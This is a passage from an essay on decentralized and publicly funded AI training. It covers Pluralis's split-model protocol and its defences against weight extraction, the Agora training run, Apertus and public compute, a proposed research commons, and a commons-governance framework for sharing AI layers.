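Pluralis wants to make it possible to pay contributors by ensuring that nobody can take a full copy of the model. It divides a model into consecutive pieces and gives each participant only one. Text passes through the pieces in turn, so the participants can train and run the model together, but none of them can run it alone. Users have to go through the network, which can charge for access and share the revenue among contributors. Pluralis describes the aim as models "owned by the collective".

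A participant could try to collect every piece of the model by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes how to prevent this by regularly changing the pieces in ways that cancel out. Suppose the first piece multiplies its input by 6 and the second by 7, so that together they multiply it by 42. The network picks a random number, say 5, then multiplies the first piece by it and divides the second by it. The pieces are now 30 and 1.4, which still multiply to 42. Later it picks 2, and they become 60 and 0.7. A thief who combines the old first piece with the new second one gets 30 × 0.7 = 21 instead of 42. The real method uses large random matrices instead of single numbers, which makes the mismatch very hard to undo.

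In tests on models with 0.5 billion and about 1 billion weights, changing the model's pieces 10,000 times left the output practically unchanged. Changing them every 30 seconds slowed the running model by 3%. A thief who tried to repair mismatched pieces by further training needed at least 60% of the text required to train from scratch.

The scrambling doesn't help if someone holds all the pieces at once, because pieces held at the same moment fit together. Long and colleagues therefore assume that any attacker has only a small share of the machines, which is reasonable for individual thieves but much less so for a state or a large company. Suppose a network keeps 15 copies of each of seven pieces and assigns places at random. An attacker with a fifth of the machines would have only a 3.5% chance of missing any given piece, and about a 78% chance of holding all seven at once. The network can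 limit each participant to one piece, but then it has to know who its participants are.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis's largest completed run. Between 14 May and 23 June 2026, 330 outside machines helped to train a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. More than half of the machines had gaming cards, so the run came much closer to training by ordinary people than Covenant-72B did. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as much text as a conventional cluster. Demand exceeded the roughly 60 places available at a time, and only 208 of the 612 internet addresses that applied ever got in.

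The model was small by current standards. A ministry running 8,000 NVIDIA H100 chips at 40% of their maximum speed could have done the same amount of calculation in about three hours. In September, Pluralis' *What is Agora?* listed a newer run with 13 billion weights, but that was a short test of the system on 62.4 billion tokens.

Pluralis also kept control of the run. It alone operated the first and last of the seven pieces, and it had four machines on each of the others. It regularly saved copies of the pieces and used an admission service to decide who could join and which piece they got. Early in the run, Pluralis's dashboard showed that the company supplied 92% of the computing power. That share fell as outsiders joined, but if all the company's machines were alike, it was still about 56% during the most productive stretch. Only Pluralis had every piece of the model. Avraham and colleagues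 acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" and describe a network without central control as a goal.

Investors hold a stake in Pluralis (Weiss, 2025, *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*) and will expect a return. A model that people must pay to use suits the investors better than one that people can download, so they have a motive to influence the rules, though there is no evidence that they have done so.

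If it worked at scale, this design could limit more kinds of capture than any licence. A network could refuse an army, charge a company that builds a product, or cap how much a ministry uses. A developer loses these controls when people download its weights. But individuals couldn't run the model offline or alter their own copy, as they can with a download, and a company in Hugging Face's position would have to send its attack log to strangers' machines. Whoever runs Pluralis's admission service can also exclude a participant by not renewing its credentials, so members would depend on that operator much as customers of a closed model depend on its host.

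### Public money and the proposed research commons

Public institutions have so far put much more computing power into a single model than projects that train over the internet. In 2025, the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus with its weights, code and a detailed account of its training data. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens, so it took roughly 13 times as much computing power as Covenant-72B. The largest training runs that year used around 100 times as much as Apertus.

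Full documentation, which Ai2's OLMo models also have, would let another group continue from the data and code if the original developer stopped publishing. But rebuilding a model takes as much computing power as training it did, so this is mostly useful to people who can get time on a supercomputer. Documentation also doesn't stop armies from using the models.

A host state could control such a project's next model through the computing time or money it grants. Apertus depends on a national supercomputer, and Ai2 has accepted money from the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA. Neither is known to have faced such pressure, so how they would respond is unknown.

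Konwinski proposes a larger project, a research commons in which scientists from many institutions would have computing power on the scale of the leading companies, access to the best models, and money from governments, philanthropists and firms. He says the participants at a meeting called Open Frontier resolved to create it. The commons is still a plan, and in his essay he doesn't give a budget or say who would allocate the chips. He concedes that it would not match the largest private budgets, and hopes that scarcity will push researchers towards ideas the companies overlook. If the commons relied on companies for models and donations, it could lose both by criticising them.

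Open Future's *In the grip of the paradox of open* (2023) described a German association's petition for a publicly funded, democratically governed European facility for training large models. The paper argued that openness "can both challenge and enable the concentration of power", and called for public computing power and shared training data alongside open models. Three years later, Europe and the United States both have programmes that give researchers time on public machines, but neither programme has produced a model that competes with the leading companies' best.

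### Whether sharing one layer is enough

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, classifies attempts like these by what people share and how they govern it. He divides AI into five layers: data, computing power, models, energy, and the field's tests and tools. He takes his account of governance from Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations. In those that lasted, users generally helped set the rules, watched one another's use, and punished small breaches lightly and serious ones more heavily.

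He argues that sharing only one layer is fragile. If a model's weights are open but its training data is undisclosed and it runs on privately owned chips, power remains as concentrated as before.

| Model | Weights | Training data | Training compute | Who set the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical open-weight model | Public | Private | The developer's | The developer |
| Covenant-72B | Public | Mostly public | The participants' | Covenant AI and Bittensor |
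| Pluralis-8B | In pieces, all of which Pluralis held | Public | Pluralis's and the participants' | Pluralis |
| Apertus | Public | Documented | A public supercomputer | Swiss public institutions |

The record of ordinary open-weight releases supports him on future models. Meta and Alibaba could each withhold their best new model because they had shared nothing that would have let others make it. But published copies are more durable than the word "fragile" suggests. GLM 5.2 was released with only its weights, and Hugging Face could still use it when closed models refused.

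Sharing more layers doesn't settle who is in charge. Covenant AI shared weights, computing power and most of its data, but still lost its network in a dispute over control. By Garrido-Merchán's own definition, a commons needs a community that makes its own rules, and none of the four entries in the table clearly has one. He also rates public computing programmes as weak on letting users take part in decisions.

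He considers computing power the hardest layer to share, because two people can't use the same chip at the same moment, whereas any number of people can copy the same weights. A pool of chips therefore needs a rule for dividing them. Suppose 1,000 households contribute one chip each and a ministry contributes 9,000. If time on the pool follows contributions, the ministry gets 90% of it, and the households are no better off relative to the ministry than before. If every member gets an equal share, the ministry has no reason to join and keeps its 9,000 chips. The households then have a pool that the ministry doesn't control, but with only a ninth of the ministry's computing power.
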